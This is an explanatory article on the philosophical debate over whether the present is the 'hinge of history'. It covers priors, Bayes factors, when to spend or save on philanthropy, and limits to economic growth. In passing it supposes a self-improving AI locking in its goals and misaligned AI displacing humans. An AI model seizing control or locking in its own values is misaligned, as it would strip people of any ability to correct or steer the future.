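# Are We Living at the Hinge of History? The Debate over Low Priors and an Anomalous Era

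## What it means to live at the hinge of history

The hinge of history is a supposed period in which people have far more power over humanity's long-run future than people at other times. The hinge of history claim is that this period is now, which would make people alive today among the most influential who will ever live. The phrase comes from the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Most of the debate has been among philosophers and donors connected with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. The question matters to them in practice because a donor who wants to shape the long-run future should spend now if there will never be a better time, but may do more good by saving if a better time is coming.

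Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he gave the idea its name. He wrote that the world had never changed as fast as in the last two centuries, and that people would soon have greater powers to transform themselves and their successors. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period". In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he extended the claim to the history of the universe. He thought it fairly likely that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings. In that case, only humanity can found a civilisation that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and he warned that "we could blow it, we could end it".

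Parfit asserted this more than he argued for it. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, found one supporting reason in the 2015 talk. Humanity lives on a single planet, so a single disaster, such as a large asteroid impact, could kill everyone. That danger recedes once people have settled other planets. Parfit (2017) made a similar point in the third volume of *On What Matters*, writing that descendants who survive the next few centuries could end the risks by spreading through the galaxy. This is a decent reason to think that the whole era before space settlement is dangerous. But it doesn't single out the present decades within that era, and nobody knows how long the era will last.

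The present debate began on an internet forum, where MacAskill (2019) argued in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that we probably are not. The post drew long replies, and he reworked it into a working paper in September 2020 and then into a chapter of a 2022 book on Parfit's legacy. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, answered in *Forecasting transformative AI* (August 2021) that plain facts about economic history already mark this century as unusual. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher and colleague of MacAskill's at Oxford, replied in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022).

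MacAskill names Karnofsky and the researcher Carl Shulman as especially strong influences on his own argument, in both the post and the chapter. His later work also moved closer to the subject Karnofsky was writing about. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a century's worth of technological progress in about a decade once AI can replace human researchers.

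### Two pictures of a decisive time

MacAskill describes two worldviews on which we might be living at the hinge of history. Both assume longtermism, roughly the view that our actions matter most for their effects on the very distant future, because civilisation might last for billions of years and most of the value at stake lies there.

One is the time of perils, a limited period of unusually high extinction risk, followed by lasting safety for a species that survives it. The astronomer Carl Sagan coined the phrase in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined that on many worlds a species discovers science, builds devices that can alter its planet, and either places limits on them or perishes. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, dates the start of Earth's own time of perils to the first atomic bomb, when humanity's threat to itself first exceeded the threats from nature. He estimates a 10 to 50 percent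 chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have escalated to nuclear war, but warns that even such a war would be far from certain to end humanity. He thinks engineered pathogens and advanced AI are more dangerous than nuclear war. Ord thinks this level of risk cannot last more than a few centuries, because people will either reduce it or it will destroy their future.

High risk alone does not make this the hinge of history. If the risk will be even higher in 300 years, the people living then may matter more than we do. If it stays high permanently, humanity probably won't get the long future that makes survival so valuable. Ord puts the total existential risk this century, meaning the risk of extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, at about one in six. If every century carried that risk, the expected wait for catastrophe would be only six centuries. For this to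 be the hinge, people now must also be able to reduce the risk, because even a high risk would give a donor no reason to spend if nobody could reduce it.

The other worldview is value lock-in, an event after which one set of values controls the future indefinitely. MacAskill associates it most closely with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, though he does not claim that either thinks the full scenario very likely. In that scenario, someone builds an AI system that can improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes it better at making further ones, and within perhaps days or weeks it is more intelligent than humanity combined. Its goals then determine what happens to every reachable star system, unless someone controls it, in which case the controller's values do. The controller could be one dictator or everyone on Earth.

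Shulman suggested a more general version of the idea that doesn't depend on a sudden leap in AI. In his version, the pivotal moment comes when one generation learns to engineer the motives and values of the next, whether through AI, genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing. He also pointed MacAskill to a passage in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* about one dominant age, perhaps "the hundredth century A.D.", that throws off the past and masters everyone who comes later. As Lewis's date shows, someone can firmly believe in lock-in and still expect it to be 8,000 years away.

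### Spending now or saving for later

"Most important time" is too vague to act on, so MacAskill replaces it with a measure he calls influentialness: the expected good that one unit of resources can do at a given time if someone spends it directly rather than investing it. (Expected good is the good in each possible outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability.) In the 2019 post, he compares two years by supposing that you can give one extra unit of resources to an altruist in either year, on condition that the altruist spends it on direct work. The year you would pick is the more influential one. For comparisons across thousands of years, he proposes measuring resources in megajoules of stored, usable energy, which might be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

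The condition about direct work matters because investing is so powerful. At a real return of 5 percent a year, a fund grows over 200 years by a factor of 1.05^200, or about 17,000. Against a future of billions of years, a delay of two centuries costs next to nothing. So in the simplest case a patient altruist should spend today only if

influentialness now > growth factor × influentialness later

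and the present has to offer opportunities about 17,000 times as good as those of 200 years' time. Investment here includes recruiting other altruists as well as saving money, since new recruits can pass the cause on to recruits of their own.

MacAskill also gives a much smaller figure. If returns exceed the growth of the world economy by one percentage point, the fund's share of the economy grows only about sevenfold in 200 years. The 17,000 figure applies to a donor who wants to buy something at a fixed price, while the figure is closer to seven for one who must outbid everybody else, for land or for political influence. For the second donor, even a moderately special present could justify spending now.

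Trammell (2020), in *Philanthropy timing and the hinge of history*, describes the hinge from the donor's side, as a time with high-impact opportunities that will soon vanish. In his model, the good a donor does at a given time depends on how much the donor spends, how fast the returns to spending diminish, and a scale factor for the opportunities of that time. MacAskill's influentialness is the scale factor. The discount rate separately includes the yearly chance that extinction or lock-in arrives before anyone can use the savings. A donor could therefore accept everything MacAskill says about influentialness and still refuse to save, for fear that extinction or lock-in will come first.

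Influence also depends on knowledge, which is the least intuitive part of the definition. Suppose a hunter-gatherer could have set the whole course of the human future but had no way of knowing it. MacAskill calls such a time pivotal but not influential, because giving the hunter-gatherer more resources would not have produced any expected good. But someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do, and could have talked him out of politics but didn't try, was highly influential, because the measure is what a person can do, whether or not they do it.

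If your successor will know more than you do, that is a reason to leave a decision about money to them. Suppose a correct decision about some sum is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If you have a 60 percent chance of deciding correctly and your successor will have an 80 percent chance, handing over the money raises its expected value from 0.6 to 0.8. Waiting is therefore better as long as it loses less than 0.2 in expected value for other reasons.

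Mogensen has a point that the line between spending and investing is hard to draw. MacAskill treats time spent recruiting altruists as investment, yet he seems to treat a lasting change in a society's values as a result of direct spending. Defining investment as any use of resources for a distant benefit would make almost everything a longtermist does count as investing, and the question of when to spend would disappear. The distinction is clear enough for money in a fund, but it is unclear for books, schools and political movements.

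### Which claim is in dispute

Several different claims are called the hinge of history hypothesis, and they are not equally likely. In his 2019 post, MacAskill asks whether ours is the most influential century, meaning the one, of all the centuries there will ever be, in which an altruist's resources do the most direct good. He soon decided that he had conflated two ideas. He told Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, that one is the period in which most of the future gets decided, and the other is the period in which extra resources do the most good. These periods can differ. Wiblin gave the example of a century in which a random number generator settles humanity's fate and nobody can stop it, so the future is decided then but no donor can affect it.

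In the 2020 paper and the 2022 chapter, MacAskill compares people instead of centuries. The claim becomes that we are among the most influential people, say the top million, out of the astronomical number who will ever live. He made the change partly because opportunities differ so much between people alive at the same time. A poor farmer in the Central African Republic, for example, has no access to whatever chances exist to safeguard the long-run future. The top million also cannot include all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, so "we" means the small group with resources to direct and some idea of where to send them.

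Parfit's claim differs slightly from both versions. He spoke of the next few centuries, while MacAskill asks about people alive today, because a donor has reason to save if the best moment comes later, whether in one century or ten. Parfit could therefore be right about the next 300 years even if MacAskill is right that our lifetimes are not the peak.

Mogensen identifies a deeper mismatch between MacAskill's version of the claim and Parfit's. MacAskill's wording assumes a vast future population, so anyone who knew his version was true would also know that humanity does not die out soon, and would have no reason to work against extinction this century. For Parfit, the hinge is the time when survival is in doubt. MacAskill partly anticipates this objection, since he thinks Parfit would have endorsed the conditional claim that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, then we are among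 the most influential people ever.

MacAskill also considers a restricted version of the claim, that we are among the most influential of the people who will live over the next 1,000 years. Greg Lewis had suggested, in a comment on the 2019 post, that only this shorter comparison matters for action. Nobody can send money back to the Axial Age, and hardly anyone can expect to send it a million years forward. The restricted version starts out much more plausible because it compares us with billions or hundreds of billions of people instead of trillions upon trillions.

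Karnofsky's "most important century" is a different sort of claim, and he gives it two meanings in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. In the weaker sense, this would be the century in which present-day humans stop driving what happens in the world. Misaligned AI or "digital people" (minds that run on computers) might take their place. In the stronger sense, whatever takes over would also lock in its values across the galaxy for billions of years, making this the most important century for all intelligent life there. If the change comes, he expects it to come through transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, chiefly by automating science and technology.

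Karnofsky says that this century is humanity's chance to shape the transition, so his claim is partly about influence. But he does not compare how much good a dollar would do at different times, such as 2021 and 2090. He calls the phrase "most important century" a wake-up call, and writes that if something even more remarkable happens five billion years from now, the general idea will still have been importantly right. Such an event would make MacAskill's century version false, though not the restricted one.

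### Priors, evidence and the funniest people in Scotland

Much of the dispute is over how strong the evidence for these claims has to be. That depends partly on the prior, the probability a person gives to a claim before looking at the specific evidence. MacAskill uses the example of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland. Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so a resident who knows nothing else relevant should put the chance at 100 in 5.4 million, or 1 in 54,000.

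Suppose that this resident then wins a comedy competition, and that such a win is 1,000 times likelier for one of the 100 funniest than for anybody else. The 1,000 is the Bayes factor: how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule for combining the two is

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

which here gives odds of about 1,000 to 54,000, a probability of just under 2 percent. That is the posterior, the probability after considering the evidence. The win was strong evidence and the resident is still very probably not among the 100. Even odds would take a Bayes factor of about 54,000. (A footnote in MacAskill's chapter defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, divided by the probability of its negation given the evidence. That ratio is the posterior odds, and readers who check his sums should use the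 standard definition.)

The starting figure of 1 in 54,000 came from what Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption, the principle that one should reason as if one were a random member of all the observers in one's reference class. The reference class is the group one counts oneself as belonging to, here the population of Scotland. To get a prior for the hinge of history claim, MacAskill replaces funniness with influentialness and Scotland with everyone who will ever live. If that group is astronomically large, the chance of being in its top million is tiny. The rule yields a number only given an estimate of how many people there will be, which is itself uncertain. MacAskill's critics emphasized that being born early in human history might well make a person more influential, though being born early does not make a Scot any funnier.

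## MacAskill's case against the claim

MacAskill thinks the hinge of history claim starts out so improbable that the available evidence cannot make it likely. He also argues that, historically, people have kept getting better at turning resources into good outcomes, so a donor should expect later people to do more with the same money.

### The base-rate argument

The starting probability depends on how many people there will be. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, or ten million centuries. If only a billion people live in each century, 10,000 trillion people are still to come. Parfit expected humanity to spread through the galaxy, which has about 100 billion stars. If people settle one star in a thousand, and each settled system supports as many people over time as Earth does, the total is a trillion trillion.

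MacAskill's version of the claim is that we are among the million most influential people who will ever live. Under the self-sampling assumption, the prior is a million divided by a trillion trillion:

10^6 / 10^24 = 10^−18

That prior is one in a million trillion, which MacAskill compares to the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row from a well-shuffled pack. He doesn't need a number that extreme. If only a hundred trillion people are yet to come, the prior is one in a hundred million, about the chance of winning a lottery.

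Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. Statisticians who use Harold Jeffreys's scale call a factor of 100 "decisive". A randomised controlled trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual cut-off for statistical significance, gives a Bayes factor of about 3 under reasonable assumptions. The factors from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so it would take about fifteen such trials, all favourable, to reach 10 million.

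MacAskill says that believers in the time of perils or value lock-in rely on informal arguments. These arguments mostly concern future events, for which there are no data. They generally don't extrapolate a trend or rely on a well-understood mechanism, and few outside critics have examined them closely. He sees no reason to give them much more weight than one good trial. But he admits that he doesn't go through Bostrom's and Ord's arguments to check. This is a real gap, because how much an informal argument should change anyone's mind depends on its content.

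MacAskill accepts that some facts favour the claim. Humanity lives on one planet, so any given sum of money is an unusually large share of total wealth, and a message can reach almost anyone at once. He thinks this should move people a long way from the prior, and he makes a similar point about today's fast economic growth. But, as with Parfit's point about asteroids, the advantage of living on one planet may last for tens of thousands of years. MacAskill concludes that the most influential people may well live in the next few thousand years rather than now.

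MacAskill argues that even if we live at an *enormously* influential time, a donor should save money for a more influential one if it is coming. This is his reply to the suggestion that living at an enormously influential time may be enough, even if it isn't the most influential. He replies similarly to the claim restricted to the next 1,000 years, arguing that it is still improbable that we can do the most good of all the people in that period.

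The restricted claim needs far weaker evidence, however. Ben Snodin, in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, imagines that donors should spend instead of save during one 20-year period in the next 1,000 years. The prior for living in that period is 20 in 1,000, or 1 in 50. Raising it to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of between 5 and 6, which two modest trials could supply. Snodin has changed the question, since a donor can live in the right 20 years without being one of the million most influential people. But donors need to answer Snodin's question, and the base-rate argument supports only ordinary caution in answering it.

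### Why the claim looks fishy

A tiny prior doesn't rule out a high posterior. The chance of dealing a shuffled pack of cards in any particular order is about 1 in 10^68, yet someone who sees the cards dealt face up should still believe what they see. MacAskill therefore needs more than a low prior to make his case.

MacAskill answers that the hinge claim is fishy as well as improbable. Suppose the cards in a pack come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs, then the same for diamonds, and so on. A shuffled pack is as likely to produce that order as any other, but perhaps nobody shuffled the pack. Say you were 99.9 percent sure beforehand that somebody had. The perfect order is quite likely if nobody shuffled and has a 1 in 10^68 chance after a proper shuffle, so you should now conclude that nobody shuffled the pack.

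MacAskill argues that if you conclude that you are among the most influential people ever, you are more likely to have made a mistake in your reasoning than to be right. Someone who concluded that they lived in the 1,047th most influential century would not have the same reason to doubt their conclusion.

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill estimated how strongly the evidence could support the claim that we live at the hinge of history. He assumed that people at the real hinge would certainly see apparent evidence of it, and asked how often people at other times would see such evidence too. If they did in one of the 100 centuries in the past 10,000 years, the rate is 1 percent. He thought that was conservative, given the birth of Christianity, the lives of Muhammad and the Buddha, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and two world wars. The Bayes factor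 is then at most 1 / 0.01 = 100.

MacAskill's 2019 prior for the century version of the claim was 1 in 100,000, which corresponds to one hinge among 100,000 centuries. If people at the hinge see the signs, and so do people in about 1,000 other centuries, then anyone who sees the signs has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of living at the hinge. After considering facts such as fast growth, MacAskill put his own posterior in 2019 between 0.1 and 1 percent, a range he said felt "very made-up and very unstable".

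The cap of 100 depends on counting every momentous period as the same kind of evidence. But the Reformation, for example, didn't give anyone a physical means of ending civilisation. No century before the twentieth had weapons that might do so, so the historical record provides no false alarm rate for that evidence. The cap therefore applies to a general feeling of living in important times. More specific evidence could be much stronger, or could be weak for other reasons.

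MacAskill gives several reasons to expect false alarms. People notice what is happening around them more easily than they imagine the future, and those who want more action on extinction risk, as he does, have a motive to overstate it. One of his examples is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rest of China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si may not have believed this, since he was trying to persuade the ruler. MacAskill also lists technologies that people feared too much, including trains and bicycles. He calls these anecdotes and says he would like to see a proper study.

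People have also made the opposite mistake, concluding that they lived in ordinary times when they didn't. A commenter on the 2019 post gave the examples of the Roman poet Lucretius and Isaac Newton, who both noticed rapid progress and explained it away. Lucretius thought the arts were still improving because the world was young. Newton, writing about 1,800 years later and only decades before the Industrial Revolution, apparently thought that comets kept wiping out intelligent species, so humans had a short past and were still catching up.

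MacAskill answered that such misses give him no reason to raise his posterior. He's right about the arithmetic, because if people at real turning points often fail to notice, then noticing is weaker evidence than he assumed. Still, the examples count against the habit of assuming that one's own time is ordinary. Another commenter guessed that most people before about 1500 saw history as stagnant or cyclical, and were right to. If so, false alarms may be rarer than MacAskill thinks, but nobody in the discussion had figures.

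Somebody has to live at the most influential time, and if they reasoned as MacAskill does, they would probably conclude that they didn't. When a commenter raised this problem, MacAskill replied that he could imagine evidence that would make him confident he was at the hinge.

In 2019 MacAskill also gave a stranger version of the fishiness argument. Our descendants might run simulations of the past, and they would probably simulate the most influential period far more often than others, much as historians study the Industrial Revolution more than fourth-century Indonesia. So if you seem to be at the hinge, you are more likely to be in a simulation, where preventing extinction matters much less because the simulators can run another simulation. MacAskill prefers the more mundane explanation that the arguments for the hinge are weak. In reply, Shulman imagined that people at the hinge can affect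 10^60 future people, and that their descendants simulate them 10^50 times. Anyone who seems to be at the hinge is then almost certainly simulated. But the simulated people reason the same way as the real ones, so they all make the same decision, and the real people's decision affects 10^60 people. This far outweighs what is at stake inside the simulations, so they should all act as if they were real.

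### Should a donor in 1600 have waited?

MacAskill designed his inductive argument to work with any prior. He considers a well-educated European in 1600 who wants to use their money to improve the long-run future. Nobody then knew about the risks from asteroids or supervolcanoes, or could have done anything about them. The donor probably believed that witches could summon storms, that mice grew out of piles of straw, and that slavery was natural. MacAskill thinks it fairly clear that the donor should have passed the money down to us. Since knowledge and opportunities are still growing, he thinks we should pass ours on as well.

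MacAskill admits that the comparison with 1970 is closer. But the idea of nuclear winter dates only from the 1980s, and population ethics, which asks how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. Nobody knows even now how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, or how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous benefit. He doesn't want donors to wait forever, because learning will eventually slow down and each generation that waits has less future left to influence.

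MacAskill considers moral progress the most important part of the comparison, but it is also the easiest to dispute. Snodin has some sympathy for the idea that there are only moral fashions, and that recent societies look better to us because they think more like us. MacAskill saw this problem in 2019. A Victorian who wanted Victorian values to win would have had good reason not to leave money to us, however much more we know. But MacAskill leans towards moral realism, roughly the view that moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone thinks, so he expects later people to get closer to those answers.

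Mogensen asks whose beliefs should determine how much good a donor in 1600 could have expected to do. If we use ours, the donor could have done a great deal, because we know things about the consequences that nobody knew then. The donor's ignorance lowers the figure only if we use the beliefs of 1600, yet MacAskill says that the probabilities in his definition are our own. Mogensen suggests using the donor's beliefs to work out what they would have chosen if they had tried to do the most good, and ours to work out how much good that choice would have done. This seems to fix this part of the argument.

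The line between spending and investing remains blurry. In a footnote, MacAskill allows that a donor in 1600 may have had one excellent opportunity, to shape the values of the age through religious institutions. If that counts as spending, 1600 may have been a very influential time, but if it counts as investing, the opportunity is left out of the comparison. The trend MacAskill sees therefore depends partly on which options he classifies as spending.

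Mogensen also objects that a rising return to spending doesn't show that anyone should save. A donor has to compare spending with investing, and the return to investing may have risen too. If the two returns have always been equal, history suggests that they are equal now, which gives no reason to prefer saving. This objection is less damaging than it looks, because invested money does its good when somebody eventually spends it, so investing now does more good if later spending does. The two returns can stay equal only if savings lose value before they are spent, for instance because governments seize them or the heirs stop caring.

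Heirs do stop caring about the values a fund was meant to serve. A commenter on the 2019 post cited limited data on two groups of people who drifted away from their values at rates of 11 and 18 percent a year over five years. At 11 percent, only about a tenth would be left after 20 years, and even with returns of 5 percent a year, the expected value of the savings would fall to about a quarter of the original sum. The commenter expected people who had held their values for longer to drift more slowly. MacAskill thinks a small fund with precise written values and carefully chosen successors can keep its yearly risk of loss below 2 percent, but the commenter doubted that anyone had ever managed a rate that low.

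The inductive argument also conflicts with the base-rate argument, as Mogensen points out. If influence has been rising until now, then we are the most influential people so far. At least 100 billion people have lived, so under the self-sampling assumption the prior for being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill still believes that we are, based on some familiar facts about science and morality. Mogensen treats this as a reason to doubt the inductive argument. But one could equally conclude that informal evidence can overcome a very low prior, which MacAskill denies when he argues against the hinge claim.

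Shulman doubts that influence has been rising at all. In a comment on the 2019 post, he argued that the good an extra person can do depends on how many people are already working on the problem. Founding a field such as AI safety or population ethics does far more good per person than making it 1 percent bigger later. He thought 1960 may well have been a much better time than 2019 for an additional altruist to work directly on existential risk. The dangers were already visible by then, since Alan Turing and other computing pioneers had discussed the possibility of advanced AI, and people had worried about engineered plagues since early in the twentieth century.

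MacAskill conceded that he had been too strong, and probably wrong, in claiming that altruists a few decades ago would not have thought of these risks. He also strongly agreed about new fields, but expected more of them to appear in future. If Shulman is right about 1960, influence has been falling for decades, and extending the trend no longer favours waiting. As Shulman noted, it favours spending now only if influence falls faster than savings grow.

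### Where MacAskill stands now

In an interview that Wiblin and Harris published in January 2020, MacAskill said that two claims seemed extraordinary to him: that one very short period settles most of how the future could go, and that we are living in that period. He has since moved a long way towards accepting both.

His 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, does not make clear whether he had already changed his view. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson read the book as claiming that the next century or so is the most important in human history. In the passage Hanson quotes, MacAskill writes that we "hold the entire future in our hands" and can be "pivotal". These are strong claims, but someone could believe them and still expect a more influential time later.

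By 2025 MacAskill's view had clearly changed. In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he co-founded, Wiblin asked him about his old scepticism. MacAskill said he had been informally comparing two ways of predicting events. One assumes that broad trends will continue and that the present is not special. The other reasons from what is driving events, even when this implies a sharp break. He thought the second had better predicted the spread of COVID-19, the arrival of the vaccine, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. He wished he had kept score more formally, and acknowledged that superforecasters, people with excellent records at prediction, don't share many of his current views.

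He also said that the evidence about AI had become much better. Researchers had documented fast growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and AI models were doing well on tests of machine learning research. He added that the next five to ten years may be special because investment in AI is going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

Both reasons bear on his earlier case. He had argued that people are bad at judging the importance of their own time, but he now thinks some have a good record. The AI trends also partly answer his complaint that arguments for a hinge didn't generally extrapolate trends. His answer to Wiblin didn't include a new prior or posterior for the hinge claim. An informal tally of four successes, picked out afterwards, is fairly weak evidence by the standard he set in 2019. The AI trends are better evidence, but people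 still disagree about where they lead. Ord, for example, told Wiblin in July 2026 that AI systems improving themselves probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

MacAskill gave a figure for something close to the hinge claim in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, the research group where he works. He expects the variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes differ in value, to shrink by about a third this century, and he attributes most of this to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. For example, a government could train an AI to enforce a constitution and put it in charge of the army and police. The government could store copies of the AI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. Such a system could last indefinitely, whereas rulers have always died and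 their successors have changed things.

A third is much less than in the lock-in story, where one moment settles almost everything. But it is an enormous share for one century out of possibly millions, and a later century could match it only by settling half of what remains. It is hard to see how someone who believes this could give only a 0.1 to 1 percent chance that this is the most *decisive* century. The chance that it is the most *influential* century, in MacAskill's sense, could still be lower, because influence depends on how much a donor can affect what gets settled.

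MacAskill still favors leaving decisions to successors who know more, but he now expects a shorter wait for them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Moorhouse ask which problems people can leave to a superintelligent AI that shares human goals, and which people must deal with sooner because the problems arise early or the chance to act on them ends early. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that many, but not all, of the problems can wait for such an AI. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, recorded in February 2026, he warned against locking in today's best guesses about a good future, since they may contain mistakes that nobody can see yet.

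## Karnofsky's case from economic growth

MacAskill's recent views depend heavily on trends in AI. In 2021 Karnofsky argued that anyone could get part of the way to a similar view without studying AI, by looking at how fast the world economy is growing and asking how long that can last.

### More economies than atoms

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, supposes that the economy keeps growing by 2 percent a year. It then doubles about every 35 years, and over 8,200 years it grows by a factor of

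1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

The Milky Way probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms. Karnofsky gets this upper limit by taking a high estimate of the galaxy's mass and treating all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element. Nobody could bring in matter from outside the galaxy in time, because nothing travels faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's. Karnofsky's assumed growth rate of 2 percent a year is cautious, since it is roughly the rate of the richest countries and the world as a whole has grown faster. At 3.5 percent, the world rate that MacAskill uses, the economy would reach the same size in about 4,700 years.

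The idea comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in *Limits to growth* (2009) that growth could not continue at current rates for another ten thousand years. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* gives his figures: an economy that doubles every 15 years grows by a factor of 10^200 over those ten thousand years, compared with 10^70 atoms.

An obvious objection appeared on the economics site Econlib (2009) the same week. Economics is about value, not matter, so people living in good enough virtual worlds could keep getting richer without using more atoms. Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* grants that this is conceivable and calculates what it would take. If each second of a person's life were worth everything the world now produces in a year, a year of that life would be worth about 3 × 10^7 times today's annual output. Even if one person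 per atom in the galaxy lived such a year, 2 percent growth would reach their combined value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky puts ten times too many seconds in a year, which delays his date by only a little over a century.) For growth to continue another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to become 20 billion times better again.

He doesn't claim to have proved that this is impossible. A commenter on the forum version of *This Can't Go On* recalled Ord's 2009 point that nobody knows the physical limit on value. But even an enormous error in the estimated limit wouldn't undermine the argument. If the limit were 10^140 times today's economy instead of 10^70, growth of 2 percent would reach it in about 16,000 years, only twice as long.

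So there can be at most about 82 more centuries of growth at this rate, unless long declines in between allow for more. Karnofsky concludes that this will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. Growth could end in stagnation, as people run out of new ideas and resources, or in a collapse from which the economy never recovers. Growth could also explode, and an economy that doubled every year would reach the limit within about 250 years, or within 20 if it doubled every month.

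### From 1 in 1,000 to 15 or 30 percent

A century of fast growth is not necessarily an important one. Karnofsky's essay on the burden of proof begins with the objection that gave him the most pause, a version of the base-rate argument that counts centuries instead of people. Humans have existed for 50,000 to 5 million years (500 to 50,000 centuries), depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the prior for any one century being the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million.

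He then asks when a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation is likely to get started. People went from the first farms to digital computers and space probes in about 10,000 years. Karnofsky therefore finds it reasonable to expect the launch at some point in the next 100,000 years, or to give it a 10 percent chance of happening in the next 10,000. Both work out at the same figure per century:

1 / 1,000 = 0.1 / 100 = 1 in 1,000

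Most of the rise from 1 in 10 million comes from expecting the decisive event early in a very long future, and that expectation is disputed. Karnofsky has other reasons to think this century is unusual, including its growth rate and how new AI research is. AI could compete with people at recognising speech and images less than a century after the first programmable electronic computers were built. The coming decades could therefore contain a large share of all the work ever done on AI. He doesn't say how much these facts should raise the probability above 1 in 1,000.

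His own estimates in 2021 were much higher. Karnofsky gave transformative AI a chance of about two in three by 2100, about one in two by 2060 and more than one in ten by 2036. If it came, he saw at least a 50 percent chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened too, he saw at least a 50 percent chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy for billions of years. For his two senses of "most important century", this gives

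weaker sense: 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

stronger sense: 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6

His "15-30%" comes from these, with some rounding down. The two ends are estimates for two different claims, not a range of uncertainty about one. Both are minimums, because each 50 percent is a minimum.

Karnofsky describes the gap between 1 in 1,000 and these figures as about 100-fold, and says that evidence about AI has to close it. The gap is actually 150-fold for the stronger sense and 300-fold for the weaker, which correspond to Bayes factors of about 180 and 430. Evidence that strong is hard to find, but these factors are far smaller than the 10 million in MacAskill's example.

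Transformative AI could also arrive this century without making it the most important one. The steam engine transformed the world, but people could still change course afterwards. If nothing locks in, people in 2300 may be able to undo whatever AI does in 2060, or may face a bigger decision of their own. Karnofsky's second and third estimates are meant to cover this possibility, but they are the least supported numbers in his calculation. His roadmap to the *"Most important century" series* lists lock-in as a weak point that he could have done more on. Economic history helps with the first estimate and perhaps the second, but it has no bearing on whether a civilisation could stay stable for a billion years.

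### MacAskill on growth and the single planet

MacAskill calls rapid economic and technological progress the strongest argument that we live at an unusually influential time. He reasons that if the future depends on how people handle a few inventions, such as AI or an especially dangerous weapon, a period of rapid invention is more likely to produce one of them.

Suppose you think it only 10 percent likely that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth. Such growth can't last much beyond 10,000 years, so MacAskill says you should give at least a 10 percent chance that these are the most influential 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that is 0.1 percent per century, which matches the 1 in 1,000 that Karnofsky reached by different reasoning. But MacAskill cautions that growth is no reason to favour our lifetimes over the next few thousand years.

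Spreading the 10 percent evenly over 10,000 years, at 0.1 percent a century, makes sense only if fast growth continues steadily for that whole time, which weakens that caveat. MacAskill thinks growth could well slow, citing slowing growth in rich countries and forecasts of a shrinking population. If fast growth began around 1800 and ends around 2200, the 10 percent is shared among four centuries, at 2.5 percent each, though the 10 percent might itself need lowering because a shorter period is less likely to include the hinge. An explosion in growth would also shorten the period.

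His other caveat is that fast change makes long-term planning harder. In a stable world, an altruist can fund projects that produce benefits centuries later, and will find good ones still unfunded because most people care only about their own time. When technology changes unpredictably, such plans go out of date. This caveat seems right for an endowment or a religious order, but it matters less to someone trying to prevent a disaster in the next 20 years.

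MacAskill also gives reasons not to overstate the importance of living on a single planet. The yearly risk of an asteroid collision is about one in 100 million, and astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across. Many mammals survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and humans are far more numerous and adaptable. A second planet would help little against the larger dangers, because almost two-thirds of Ord's one-in-six estimate for this century comes from misaligned AI, which could probably reach a second planet as well.

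The other advantages of a single planet could last well into the age of space travel. Light takes less than an hour to cross the asteroid belt from side to side, so one person could still address everyone in a civilisation that had settled the inner solar system. Distance would become a serious obstacle only once people settled other star systems, the nearest of which is four light-years away.

### Has growth been speeding up all along?

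Karnofsky's argument for an explosion draws on David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for Open Philanthropy. Roodman took estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and found that the larger the economy became, the faster it tended to grow. He explains the mechanism with a toy economy. In one generation, it doubles its workers, capital, skills and technology. Doubling the first three doubles output, as adding a second copy of the economy would. Doubling technology doubles output again, so it rises from 1 to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy triples every input in the next generation, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

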